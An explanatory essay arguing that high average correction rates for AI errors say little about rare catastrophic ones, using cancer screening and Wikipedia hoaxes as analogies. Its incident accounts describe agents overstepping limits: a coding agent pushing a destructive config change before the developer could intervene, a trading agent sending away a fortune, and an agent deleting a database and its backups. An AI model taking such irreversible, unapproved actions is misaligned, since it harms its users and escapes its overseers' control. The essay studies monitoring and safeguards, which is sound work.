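# Why catching most AI errors may not prevent the catastrophic ones

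## The claim that AI errors correct themselves, and the objection to it

AI systems make errors every day, and most of the visible ones do little harm. A user spots a wrong answer, a test fails, or a programmer restores a file from a backup. Some people conclude that AI errors, as distinct from deliberate abuse of AI, are unlikely ever to cause a catastrophe, because people catch them and keep getting better at it. The objection is that people are more likely to correct errors that are slow, visible and easy to undo than errors that are fast, hidden and permanent, so a high average rate of correction may reveal little about the worst cases.

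The dispute matters most for AI agents, which are AI systems with tools that let them act as well as answer. They can run code, send messages or move money. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text. A person usually decides whether to act on a chatbot's answer, but an agent's mistake may take effect before anyone can check it.

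### Two errors, one of them repaired

According to Blended Labs' *How I took down prod*, a developer was working with a coding agent on the team's Kubernetes cluster on the morning of 29 June 2026. Kubernetes is software that runs an organisation's services across many machines. The team described every service in files in a Git repository, which keeps every past version of each file. A program named Flux read those files every few minutes and made the cluster match them, deleting anything they left out.

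The agent was trying to find out why one service kept failing to deploy when it found a block of configuration that looked like a duplicate. It said it would remove the block, and at 12:15 it pushed the change before the developer could press Escape. The developer objected at once, but Flux had already read the new version. The block was the root configuration, which pointed to everything else, including Flux's own instructions, and Flux deleted it. Only one of about a dozen services still showed up.

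The developer recognised the cause immediately, having once made the same mistake without using an AI. A change restoring the file went in at 12:19, but the program that should have read the file had deleted itself, so the developer had to apply the configuration to the cluster directly. After a 90-second wait, everything was back, roughly 11 minutes after the developer noticed the problem.

The other error happened in February 2026. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had set up a trading agent named Lobstar Wilde. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Pash gave it a wallet with $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL, an account on X and the task of turning the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and sent 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet. Soon afterwards, a user on X asked the agent for 4 SOL to pay for an uncle's tetanus treatment. The agent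 sent the user all of those tokens.

According to Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, that was about 1,000 times the intended number and was worth roughly $250,000 at the time. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives a value of $441,000 in its public log of AI incidents, under the entry *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). Sikder attributes the error to a software bug, while the OECD attributes it to a misreading of the request. A later post from the agent's account gave the intended gift as $4 and described the rest as an accident. The transfer stood, and only the recipient could have returned the tokens, because a blockchain is a shared ledger on which no one can reverse a completed payment.

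Blended Labs had a stored copy of the state it wanted to restore and the authority to restore it, while Pash had neither. Noticing the problem was not the hard part in either case.

### Terms

An *error* is an action or output by an AI system that has harmful effects which its developer and user did not intend and the system did not foresee. *Correction* means noticing an error and stopping or undoing its effects before the harm becomes lasting. Both parts are required, so the agent's post about the lost tokens was not a correction. The *correction rate* is the share of errors in a stated class that someone or something corrects. The class matters because we can't infer the correction rate for payment errors from the rate for spreadsheet errors.

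Whether an error can be corrected depends on two lengths of time. The *detection delay* runs from the error to the moment someone or something notices it. The *correction window* runs from the error to the point after which nobody can prevent or undo its harm. Correction succeeds only if the detection delay plus the repair time is shorter than the correction window. At Blended Labs, the delay was moments, the repair took 11 minutes, and the window was long because the old file would remain available. For the token transfer, the window closed when the payment went through, so even immediate detection would have been too late.

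An *irreversible error* is one whose effects nobody can undo by any means available when someone notices it. So irreversibility depends on circumstances as well as on the kind of action. Deleting a database is reversible if a good backup exists, but much less so if the agent deletes the backups too, as in the incident described in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

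A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Anthropic makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a near miss inside the company. During a long session, the agent tried to kill processes across some two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check stopped the commands before they ran.

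The *catastrophic tail* consists of the rare errors that cause the most severe harm, on the scale of a society or larger. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if rare extreme events make up a large part of the total. Earthquake damage is an example, because a few disasters can do more damage than decades of tremors. A *selection effect* is a difference between a filtered group and the whole it came from, caused by the filter. For example, someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net might wrongly conclude that the lake has no small fish, because small fish slip through the net.

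Unintended error is only one way for AI to do harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates the risks of artificial general intelligence largely by who, if anyone, has bad intent. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches very skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. In *misuse*, the user deliberately instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. In *misalignment*, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. In a *mistake*, the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would. For example, an agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out. A fourth area, *structural risk*, covers harm from interactions among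 many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault.

Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes from misalignment by what the system knew, and they define "knowing" very broadly. They count a bias that training has made instinctive as knowledge, so some cases that look like honest blunders count as misalignment. They also say that the risk areas overlap. Their definition of a mistake is narrower in one respect than the definition of error above, since it requires a short sequence of outputs and direct harm. Bad advice that causes harm over several years would count as an error but fits their definition of a mistake poorly. They left mistakes out of the paper's scope because they judged severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment.

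### The inference and the objection as arguments

The optimistic inference usually appears as a remark rather than an argument. Written out, it runs:

1. A catastrophe from AI error requires at least one error that nobody corrects in time. (Definition: this follows from the meaning of correction.)
2. People, software and the AI systems themselves correct most AI errors. (Fact, and open to measurement.)
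3. Correction has improved with practice and will go on improving. (Fact as regards the past, forecast as regards the future.)
4. Therefore AI error is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. (Forecast.)

The conclusion depends on the rarely stated assumption that people correct potentially catastrophic errors about as often as other errors. Suppose AI systems make a million errors, ten of which could be catastrophic. Correcting 99% of the million would leave 10,000 uncorrected, and these could include all ten of the potentially catastrophic errors or none of them.

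The objection goes after that unstated premise:

1. Correction is a filter, which removes some errors and leaves the others. (Definition.)
2. An error passes the filter if its harm is complete before anyone can act, if nobody notices it in time, or if nobody has the means to undo it. (Definition: these are the ways in which correction can fail.)
3. Errors capable of causing a catastrophe are fast, hidden or irreversible more often than errors in general. (Fact, if true, and the premise most open to dispute.)
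4. The correction rates that anyone has measured come almost entirely from ordinary errors. (Fact.)
5. Therefore a high average correction rate is weak evidence about the catastrophic tail. (Conclusion about evidence. It forecasts nothing.)

An optimist can grant most of this. The main disagreement is over whether dangerous errors are harder to correct than ordinary ones, and the answer is not obvious. One could argue that they are easier to catch, because large harms tend to be conspicuous and people guard a power grid more closely than a spreadsheet. Even if the objection succeeds, it only removes a reason for confidence, without establishing how likely disaster is. To conclude that catastrophe is likely, one must also predict that people will give AI systems work in which a single uncorrected error can cause society-wide harm.

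### How often anyone catches the errors

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the best evidence that most errors are subject to some check. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other firms' software uses to access Claude. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as editing a file or sending a message. For each one, they estimated whether any safeguard was in place (such as restricted permissions or required human approval), whether a human was involved, and whether anyone could reverse the action.

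| What Anthropic estimated | Share of actions | Per million actions of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| At least one safeguard | 80% | 200,000 with none apparent |
| A human involved in some way | 73% | 270,000 with none apparent |
| A human involved, simplest tasks | 87% | 130,000 with none apparent |
| A human involved, most complex tasks | 67% | 330,000 with none apparent |
| Irreversible | 0.8% | 8,000 apparently irreversible |

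Claude classified each tool call by reading it together with the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. For privacy reasons the researchers could not inspect the underlying customer data, but they checked the method against internal data where they could. In those checks Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement when there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds. However, the figures could also miss some human involvement, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work at a later stage that Claude cannot see.

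The larger difficulty is that the percentages are shares of actions, nearly all of which may have been correct. The study does not count errors, so no one can calculate a correction rate from it. A human was involved in 73% of actions, but this does not mean that humans caught 73% of the errors, or any particular share of them.

The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions also needs careful interpretation. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and most such emails are presumably fine. At 0.8%, a million actions would include 8,000 irreversible ones. If one in a thousand of those were an error (a figure chosen purely for illustration), there would be eight irreversible errors, most of them embarrassing rather than disastrous. But agents take a great many actions, and a billion would include eight million irreversible ones.

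The sampling method skews the average towards safer uses. The researchers sampled individual tool calls, so a coding session with 500 file edits counts 500 times as much as a session with a single bank transfer. Software engineering made up almost half of the sample, and in that field people routinely test work before release and keep old versions. Agents in finance or medicine have fewer such safeguards. Anthropic likewise warns that its reassuring averages "can obscure deployments at the frontier".

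The study's strongest support for the objection is that human involvement falls from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. The share with no apparent human involvement is therefore about two and a half times as high on the most complex tasks. Anthropic suggests two reasons: approving each step becomes impractical as steps multiply, and complex work may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. But complex tasks are not necessarily dangerous. One of the study's examples is writing a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and a faulty compiler mostly inconveniences its author.

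A human's presence doesn't guarantee that an error will be caught, either. For its article on auto mode, Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace one request for permission with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943, and the other 110 would still have got through. Anthropic was arguing for a product change, and the testers might have been more careful with their own code. Even so, 13.6% is far below 73%, which is a reason not to assume that a human who was involved would have noticed an error.

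Agents also repair some of their own errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) measures how often, using 1,403 errors marked in 1,259 recorded runs of agents doing tasks in browsers and desktop programs. Two language models proposed the labels and three researchers checked every one. An error counted as repaired if the agent resolved it without outside help before the run ended. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure city into the browser's address bar, noticed one step later, and reopened the airline's site three steps after that.

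Agents repaired just over half: 54.8% of 1,202 errors in the main set of computer tasks, which covered browsers as well as desktop programs, and 32.8% of 201 errors in a separate set of web tasks. Repairs were usually quick, with a median of two steps in the main set and three in the web set, but the slowest took 78 steps. An agent that fixed only some of its errors was hardly better off than one that fixed none. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 20.6% when they repaired none and 18.0% when they repaired some. (Runs with partial repair contain at least two errors, so they may have been harder to begin with.)

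These are benchmark runs, in which a wrong click does no harm. Duan and colleagues also count as an error any incorrect state that might lead to failure, including pointless switching between pages, so most of the errors they count are much milder than the ones in dispute. All four models they examined had newer versions by the time the study came out in October.

Recovery rates rise sharply when something prompts the agent. *Wink* (2026), a paper on coding agents, evaluates a system that watches for misbehaviour and steps in with guidance. Agents recovered in 90.93% of cases with a single intervention and 79.07% of those with several. But the system intervenes only when it detects something, so these rates exclude the errors it missed, which are the ones that matter when asking what gets through a filter.

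In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service. They calculated an agent's safety score by multiplying the probability that it violates a constraint by the average severity of its violations (each rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1), then subtracting the result from 1. They left this score out of their overall reliability figure because averaging it with other measures could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

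The safety score also involves averaging. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Most people would not consider these agents equally safe. Because severity is capped at 1, a ruinous violation also counts no more than a serious one. This design is sensible for customer service, where the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, but it was not meant to measure catastrophes.

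No published study gives a correction rate for deployed agents across all their errors. Calculating one would require counting the errors, including those nobody noticed at the time, and recording what happened after each. Anthropic cannot reliably link the separate requests it receives through its API into sessions, so it may see a bad action without being able to see the repair. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the firms deploying agents keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools for investigators. These records would help with reported errors, but unreported ones would still be missing from the count.

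### Whether catching improves with practice

The case that errors get corrected is strong for human error. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point to casinos that rotate their dealers, hospital staff who count surgical instruments, and double-entry bookkeeping. These methods work because human mistakes follow a pattern. People make more mistakes when they are tired or at the edge of their knowledge, and they often admit to being unsure. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make mistakes at seemingly random points and remain just as confident when they do, so the old methods only partly work for them.

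Some of that is now out of date. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate, has improved noticeably in recent models. The newest models also broke constraints much less often, which supports the optimists. Agents improved less at telling their individual successes from their failures. On the general-assistance benchmark, this ability had not noticeably improved, and in some of the latest models it had got worse. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains across their combined reliability measures, excluding safety, over 24 months of model releases.

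People also adapt as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Yet the share of sessions in which users let it act without any approval also rises with experience, from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That interpretation seems reasonable, but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, so an interruption is not always a correction.

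Agents also appear to be getting better at repairing their own errors. In the runs that Duan and colleagues studied, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%. Within a single run, an agent that had already fixed one error went on to fix 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of later errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent reuses what worked the first time. That may well explain part of the gap, but the comparison also has a selection effect. An error type enters the same-type group only if the agent has already fixed an example of it, so the group is weighted towards types the agent can fix, and some of the gap would appear even if the agent had learned nothing.

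## How correction changes the mix of errors that remain

Suppose that AI systems make 10,000 errors, of which 9,990 are ordinary and 10 are dangerous. People and software correct 99% of the ordinary errors but only 20% of the dangerous ones. The overall correction rate is 98.9%, and about 108 errors remain, 8 of them dangerous. The dangerous share of errors has risen from 0.1% before correction to 7.4% after it.

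Suppose that better checks raise the correction rate for ordinary errors to 99.9%, but the rate for dangerous ones stays the same. The overall rate rises to 99.8%, and the number of uncorrected errors falls by 83%, from 108 to about 18, but that total still includes 8 dangerous ones.

The better checks have made nothing worse, even though dangerous errors have jumped to 44% of the errors that remain. The risk depends on how many dangerous errors get through, and their share can rise solely because the checks remove harmless ones.

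These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on the assumption that people correct only 20% of the 10 dangerous errors. If they corrected 99% of them, as they do with the other errors, an average of 0.1 dangerous errors would get through instead of 8, and the mix wouldn't change.

### The covariance of correction and severity

To calculate the harm done by uncorrected errors, we also need the *severity* of each error, meaning the harm it would do if nobody corrected it. We can sort errors into classes, each with a share of all errors, *p*, a correction rate, *c*, and an average severity, *s*. The expected harm per error is then the sum of *p*(1 − *c*)*s* over all the classes.

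That average equals the mean of *s* minus the mean of *c* × *s*. The *covariance* of two quantities measures whether they tend to be high together, and by definition it is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. Substituting gives:

expected harm per error = (1 − mean *c*) × (mean *s*) − cov(*c*, *s*)

The first term is the estimate someone would make from the averages alone, and the covariance adjusts it. If the covariance is negative, people correct severe errors less often than mild ones, and the true harm is higher than the estimate. If it is zero, the estimate is right. If it is positive, people correct severe errors more often than mild ones, and the true harm is lower than the estimate.

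In this example, each ordinary error has a severity of 1 and each dangerous error has a severity of 1,000. The table shows three patterns of correction with almost the same overall correction rate.

| Covariance | Ordinary errors corrected | Dangerous errors corrected | Overall correction rate | Harm from 10,000 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 99% | 20% | 98.9% | about 8,100 |
| Zero | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.9% | about 220 |
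| Positive | 98.9% | 99.9% | 98.9% | about 120 |

The harm in the top row is about 37 times as high as in the middle row. In the top row, raising the correction rate for ordinary errors to 99.9% would cut the harm only from 8,100 to 8,010. Raising the rate for dangerous errors from 20% to 30% would cut it from 8,100 to 7,100, although the overall correction rate would rise by a hundredth of a percentage point.

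Evolutionary biologists use the same mathematics in *Price's equation*, which describes how selection changes the average value of a trait in a population. According to *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), the change due to selection is the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. For errors, the trait is severity and "fitness" is the chance of escaping correction. In the example, average severity is 2 among all errors and 75 among those that escape correction.

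The biological version also shows that the formula needs few assumptions. The covariance captures the whole effect of selection even if the relationship is far from straight, although a covariance usually measures how well a straight line fits. The formula also holds regardless of why severe errors escape, but it treats all errors within a class as alike. If a class called "payment errors" includes both small overcharges and emptied accounts, the same problem recurs within that class.

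### What a high average can rule out

An average correction rate of 99% leaves 1% of errors uncorrected. In the worst case for a given class, all the uncorrected errors belong to it. A class that makes up 2% of errors could therefore have up to half its errors uncorrected. In general, if a class makes up a share *p* of all errors and the average correction rate is mean *c*, the correction rate for that class can't be lower than 1 − (1 − mean *c*)/*p*, or zero if that is negative.

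| Share of all errors in the class | Lowest correction rate possible with a 99% average |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 5% | 80% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less | 0% |

So people could correct 99% of all errors and still miss every error in a class that makes up 1% of errors or less. To guarantee that they corrected at least 90% of the dangerous class in the example, which makes up 0.1% of errors, the overall correction rate would have to reach 99.99%. For a class that makes up one in a million errors, it would have to reach 99.99999%.

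Real classes can be this small. Only 0.8% of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible. If errors had the same mix as actions (nobody knows whether they do), people could correct 99% of errors without correcting any of the irreversible ones. Claude also rated each action's risk from 1 to 10. Groups with high average ratings included moving containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory (4.8) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4). Anthropic describes such higher-risk actions as rare in overall traffic and suspects that many of the riskiest were tests, but an average over all traffic would reveal almost nothing about them.

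A high average correction rate limits how many errors get through, which is useful if there is also a limit on how bad each one can be. Suppose a company's agent can spend at most $100 at a time. If 99% of its errors are corrected, its average loss can't exceed $1 per error, whichever errors escape. But this reasoning works only with a known limit on severity, and a low enough limit is hard to find if severity is heavy-tailed.

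Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies similar reasoning to AI evaluations. He argues that excellent average performance can conceal rare, severe failures, and that when a model scores 99.9% on a benchmark, its few failures reveal more than the score does. Examining those failures is useful, but it won't uncover any that the grader missed, because they are counted as successes in the 99.9%.

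None of this shows that the risk is high. If people correct 99% of ordinary errors, the overall correction rate is 99% when they also correct 99% of dangerous errors, and 98.92% when they correct only 20% of them. An estimate from a random sample of 10,000 errors would have a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, which is larger than the difference. A bigger sample wouldn't solve the problem either, because nobody knows the correction rate for ordinary errors precisely enough to notice a gap of 0.08 points.

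A high average correction rate is therefore nearly as likely in the dangerous world as in the safe one, so observing one shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of which world we live in. It offers little reassurance, but someone could still think catastrophe unlikely for another reason, such as a belief that AI systems don't control anything that could cause one. If that belief is correct, the dangerous class contains no errors to correct.

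### A truism and a testable claim

Part of the objection is true by definition, so anyone who investigates a catastrophe caused by AI error will find that correction failed, just as every flood in a protected town got past the flood defences. Dangerous errors could still be the easiest to correct.

The same truism can enter the formula if severity means the harm an error actually did. Corrected errors do no lasting harm, so correction and actual harm would have a negative covariance even if people chose which errors to correct at random. So severity has to mean potential harm, and whoever estimates it shouldn't know how the error turned out.

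The substantive claim is that some traits visible at the time of an error predict whether it will escape correction, and that these traits are more common among errors that could cause a catastrophe. Irreversibility is one candidate. An investigator could sample agent errors, mark which actions were irreversible before looking at what happened next, and then compare correction rates. A lower rate for the irreversible actions would link the trait to escape, but not to severity. If most irreversible errors were emails to the wrong customer, they could escape often, and severe errors might still be no more likely to escape than minor ones.

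The full test isn't yet possible for deployed agents because nobody knows what share of all their errors gets corrected. But researchers have studied some other filters closely enough to check both links.

### Cancers that surface between screenings

Women in a breast cancer screening programme have regular mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. A tumour's *sojourn time* is how long a mammogram could detect it before it causes symptoms. If women are screened every two years, a slow tumour with a sojourn time of three years will be detectable at one or more screenings. A fast tumour with a sojourn time of six months has only a one-in-four chance of being detectable at any. If the two kinds were equally common and mammograms never missed a detectable tumour, screening would find four slow tumours for every fast one, and all the tumours it missed would be fast.

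Epidemiologists call this *length bias*. *The screening mammography paradox* compares it to reaching into a new bag of potato chips, where you are more likely to pull out a big one. *Methodologic Issues in the Evaluation of Early Detection Programs*, in the textbook Holland-Frei Cancer Medicine (2003), warns that, as a result, the cancers most likely to escape detection may be the ones most likely to kill.

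An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a normal mammogram and before the next is due. Niraula, Biswanger and colleagues (2020), in *Incidence, Characteristics, and Outcomes of Interval Breast Cancers*, used health records from the Canadian province of Manitoba to follow 69,025 women aged 50 to 64, who had 212,579 screening mammograms between 2004 and 2010. Screening found 705 invasive cancers, and doctors diagnosed another 206 within two years of a normal result. Over a median follow-up of seven years, 20 women in the screen-detected group and 29 in the interval group died of breast cancer. Interval cancers made up 23% of the cancers in these two groups and caused 59% of the breast cancer deaths.

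Comparing those deaths makes screening look more selective for milder tumours than it is. Screening diagnoses cancer earlier, so a woman appears to live longer after diagnosis even if she dies on the same day as she would have otherwise. Adjusting for this *lead-time bias* reduced the hazard of death for interval cancers from 5.4 to 3.6 times that for screen-detected cancers. Earlier treatment may also save some of the women whose cancers screening finds, which is a benefit of correction and doesn't show that their tumours were milder to begin with.

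The tumours' traits are better evidence. In Manitoba, 49% of interval cancers were grade III, the grade with the most abnormal cells, compared with 25% of screen-detected cancers. Nykänen, Sudah and colleagues (2024), in *Radiological features of screening-detected and interval breast cancers and subsequent survival*, measured growth directly at a hospital in eastern Finland. They looked for cancers that radiologists had overlooked on an earlier mammogram and compared each tumour's volume then with its volume at diagnosis. The 28 interval cancers grew by an average of 0.47% a day, and the 99 screen-detected ones by 0.21%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the interval group was small and its growth rates varied widely, but length bias would predict faster growth in interval cancers.

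The frequency of screening matters too. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) reviewed studies in which interval cancers were about 15% of the cancers in women screened every year (from one study), 17–30% with screening every two years and 32–38% with screening every three. The programmes differed in other ways, so this is only a rough comparison. Radiologists who re-examined the earlier mammograms classified only 20–25% of interval cancers as ones that should have been caught, so more careful reading of the same images would still have missed most of them.

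In the review, interval cancers had a worse prognosis than screen-detected cancers but a similar prognosis to cancers in women who weren't screened. This counts against a simple version of the selection story, in which screening removes the mild cancers and leaves a group that looks worse than an unfiltered one. Results from Manitoba were mixed. Grade III tumours made up 49% of interval cancers and 42% of cancers found outside the programme, but 14% of women with interval cancers died of breast cancer, compared with 19% of women diagnosed outside the programme. Neither comparison isolates the effect of screening, because women who skip it may differ in health and habits, and doctors may find their cancers later. Interval cancers probably look worse than screen-detected cancers partly because the screen-detected group is unusually mild.

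The extreme case is *overdiagnosis*, in which screening finds a cancer that would never have caused harm. An example in the US National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* starts with 1,000 people who have a progressive cancer, 40% of whom are alive after five years. Screening then finds 2,000 more people with cancers that would never have progressed. Five-year survival rises to 80%, but the same number of people die. AI correction rates can be inflated in the same way. Duan and colleagues counted pointless switching between pages as an error, so an agent that reliably stops doing it will have a higher correction rate without being any less likely to make a catastrophic error.

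*A stochastic model for calibrating the survival benefit of screen-detected cancers* (2012) estimates how much length bias distorts a real screening record, using data from one arm of a large Swedish trial and the screening that followed it. Without adjustment, screening appeared to cut breast cancer deaths by 57% over 25 years. After adjustment, the reduction was 30%, about half as large. Length bias accounted for about 15 percentage points of the difference and lead-time bias for about 12.

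A recent trial shows that a filter can catch more cases while letting through only slightly fewer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Sensitivity*, here the share of cancers that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. Interval cancers, which surfaced in the two years after screening, fell from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women. These figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, so AI support helped find about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2.

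Most of the extra cancers probably would not have surfaced before the next screening. Some might have become dangerous later, and finding those early could still save lives. The fall in interval cancers was too small to distinguish from chance, and the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. But anyone who judged the change by sensitivity alone would expect a bigger drop in missed cancers than the trial found.

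The comparison with AI is imperfect in several ways. A tumour's growth rate helps determine both how likely it is to appear between screenings and how likely it is to kill. No known mechanism ties speed to severity so closely in AI errors, and an agent can make a harmless typing mistake as quickly as a disastrous transfer. Mammograms also happen on fixed dates, whereas software can check every action before an agent takes it, so no errors fall between checks. For these two reasons, the analogy may make AI look worse than it is. It may also make AI look better than it is, because a cancer that appears between screenings eventually causes symptoms and is recorded in a registry, so researchers can count the cases that screening missed. Some AI errors may never be noticed, and others could harm a whole society, which a single tumour can't do.

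### Hoaxes that outlast the patrol

Wikipedia's filter relies on human judgment, so it is closer to the checks that people apply to AI output. Trusted volunteers patrol new articles and flag any that look false. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 hoax articles on the English Wikipedia, each about something that didn't exist or wasn't as described. They included only articles that someone had flagged as hoaxes and editors had then deleted, and they measured how long each one lasted between the patrol and the flag.

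Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of the patrol, 92% within a day, 94% within a week and 96% within a month. About one hoax in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of surviving at least another month and an 18% chance of surviving at least another year. One article, about an invented war called the Bicholim conflict, earned Wikipedia's "good article" status and kept it for about five years.

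The share of hoaxes caught each day can fall over time even if no individual hoax becomes harder to detect. Vaupel and Yashin (1985) explain in *Heterogeneity's ruses* that the members of a mixed population at highest risk tend to leave first, so the pattern for the whole group can differ greatly from the pattern for any individual. Suppose editors catch 90% of crude hoaxes and 1% of polished ones each day, starting with 900 crude and 100 polished. They will catch 81% of the hoaxes on the first day, 43% of the remainder on the second and 8% on the third. Another possible explanation on Wikipedia is that editors pay less attention to an article once it has passed patrol. The survival figures alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

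The articles' traits are informative because they were visible from the start. Kumar and colleagues compared "failed" Wikipedia hoaxes, which editors caught during patrol, with 301 "successful" ones, which passed patrol, lasted at least a month and averaged at least five views a day. The median successful hoax had 11 links to other Wikipedia articles, almost as many as the 12 in a genuine article, while the median failed hoax had none. People who had registered within the previous hour wrote 60% of the failed hoaxes but only 25% of the successful ones.

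Using traits like these, a statistical model could predict whether a hoax would get past patrol with 66% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The substantive claim requires this kind of evidence, though escape was far from fully predictable. Kumar and colleagues point out that some hoaxes may have survived because a patroller was careless and few people read the article afterwards.

The link between escape and severity is weaker. If a hoax does more harm when more people read it, its daily views roughly measure its potential severity. Among hoaxes that lasted at least a week, those with more daily views tended to disappear slightly sooner, with a correlation of −0.23 between daily views and survival time. This suggests a positive covariance between correction and severity, as skeptics would expect if scrutiny rises with the stakes. But the effect was so weak that hoaxes that survived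 longer still collected more views in total, and 24 of them passed 10,000.

The errors that remain also depend on what evidence the check uses. Kumar and colleagues showed people pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and asked them to pick out the hoax without looking anything up. The participants were right 66% of the time. They tended to suspect short articles with few links, though the hoaxes in the test were generally longer than the genuine articles. A model that could also use the author's editing history and earlier mentions of the subject elsewhere on Wikipedia was right 86% of the time. When the researchers ran their model on Wikipedia, it picked out an article about a fictitious popcorn entrepreneur that had survived for almost seven years. A check that uses different evidence can therefore catch some of the errors an earlier check missed.

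That discovery also shows a weakness in the survival figures, which cover only hoaxes that someone eventually found. If another 1,000 had remained undetected, the share flagged within a day would have been 88% instead of 92%. Any correction rate for AI errors that leaves out unnoticed ones is biased upward in the same way, and nobody can calculate the size of that bias from the caught errors alone.

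The biggest difference between hoaxes and AI errors is that hoaxes are deliberate. Hoaxers want their work to survive, and some seem to have planted mentions of the invented subject in other articles beforehand. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) describes hoaxes as a subtler threat than vandalism, which is much more widespread. Nobody is trying to disguise an AI error, but language models often produce wrong answers in the same polished, confident style as right ones, which could have a similar effect on a reader who judges by appearance.

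Hoaxes also provide evidence about only one way that errors escape correction, which is by going unnoticed. Once somebody notices a hoax, an editor can delete the page, although copies of the false claim may survive in books. Hoaxes therefore provide little evidence about errors that do their damage too quickly to be stopped or that can't be reversed.

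## Errors too fast or too well hidden to catch

Some errors escape correction because, like hoaxes, they go unnoticed for a long time. Others do their damage so fast that nobody has a chance to notice and correct them first.

### The race between detection and harm

Suppose someone watching an agent is equally likely to notice an error in each second that it remains unnoticed. The detection delay then follows an *exponential distribution*. If the mean delay is *m* and the error takes time *w* to cause its full harm, the watcher has a 1 − e^(−*w*/*m*) chance of noticing it before then. The table uses a mean delay of one minute.

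| Time until the harm is complete | Chance of noticing in time | Chance of stopping it in time if the response takes 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 14% | 0% |
| 103 seconds | 82% | 70% |
| 5 minutes | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| 1 hour | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If stopping the agent takes 30 seconds, nobody can stop a nine-second error, however closely they watch. Even if stopping it were instant, a watcher would need a mean detection delay of about two seconds to notice 99% of nine-second errors before they finished, and few people can watch a screen that closely all day.

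The formula also shows how the correction rate could fall without anyone becoming less careful. If agents worked ten times as fast, an error that now takes 103 seconds would take about 10, and the chance of noticing it in time would drop from 82% to 16%. To keep that chance at 82%, people would have to notice errors much faster or have software monitor the agents.

Real detection delays are less regular than this. An agent that runs overnight may have nobody watching it until morning, so the average delay over a week would be too long for the day and too short for the night. The model is also too strict in treating every error as either finished or prevented. Many errors do their harm gradually, so a late response still prevents some of it.

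### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-documented example of a fast error involves conventional software, not AI. Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, describes what happened. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

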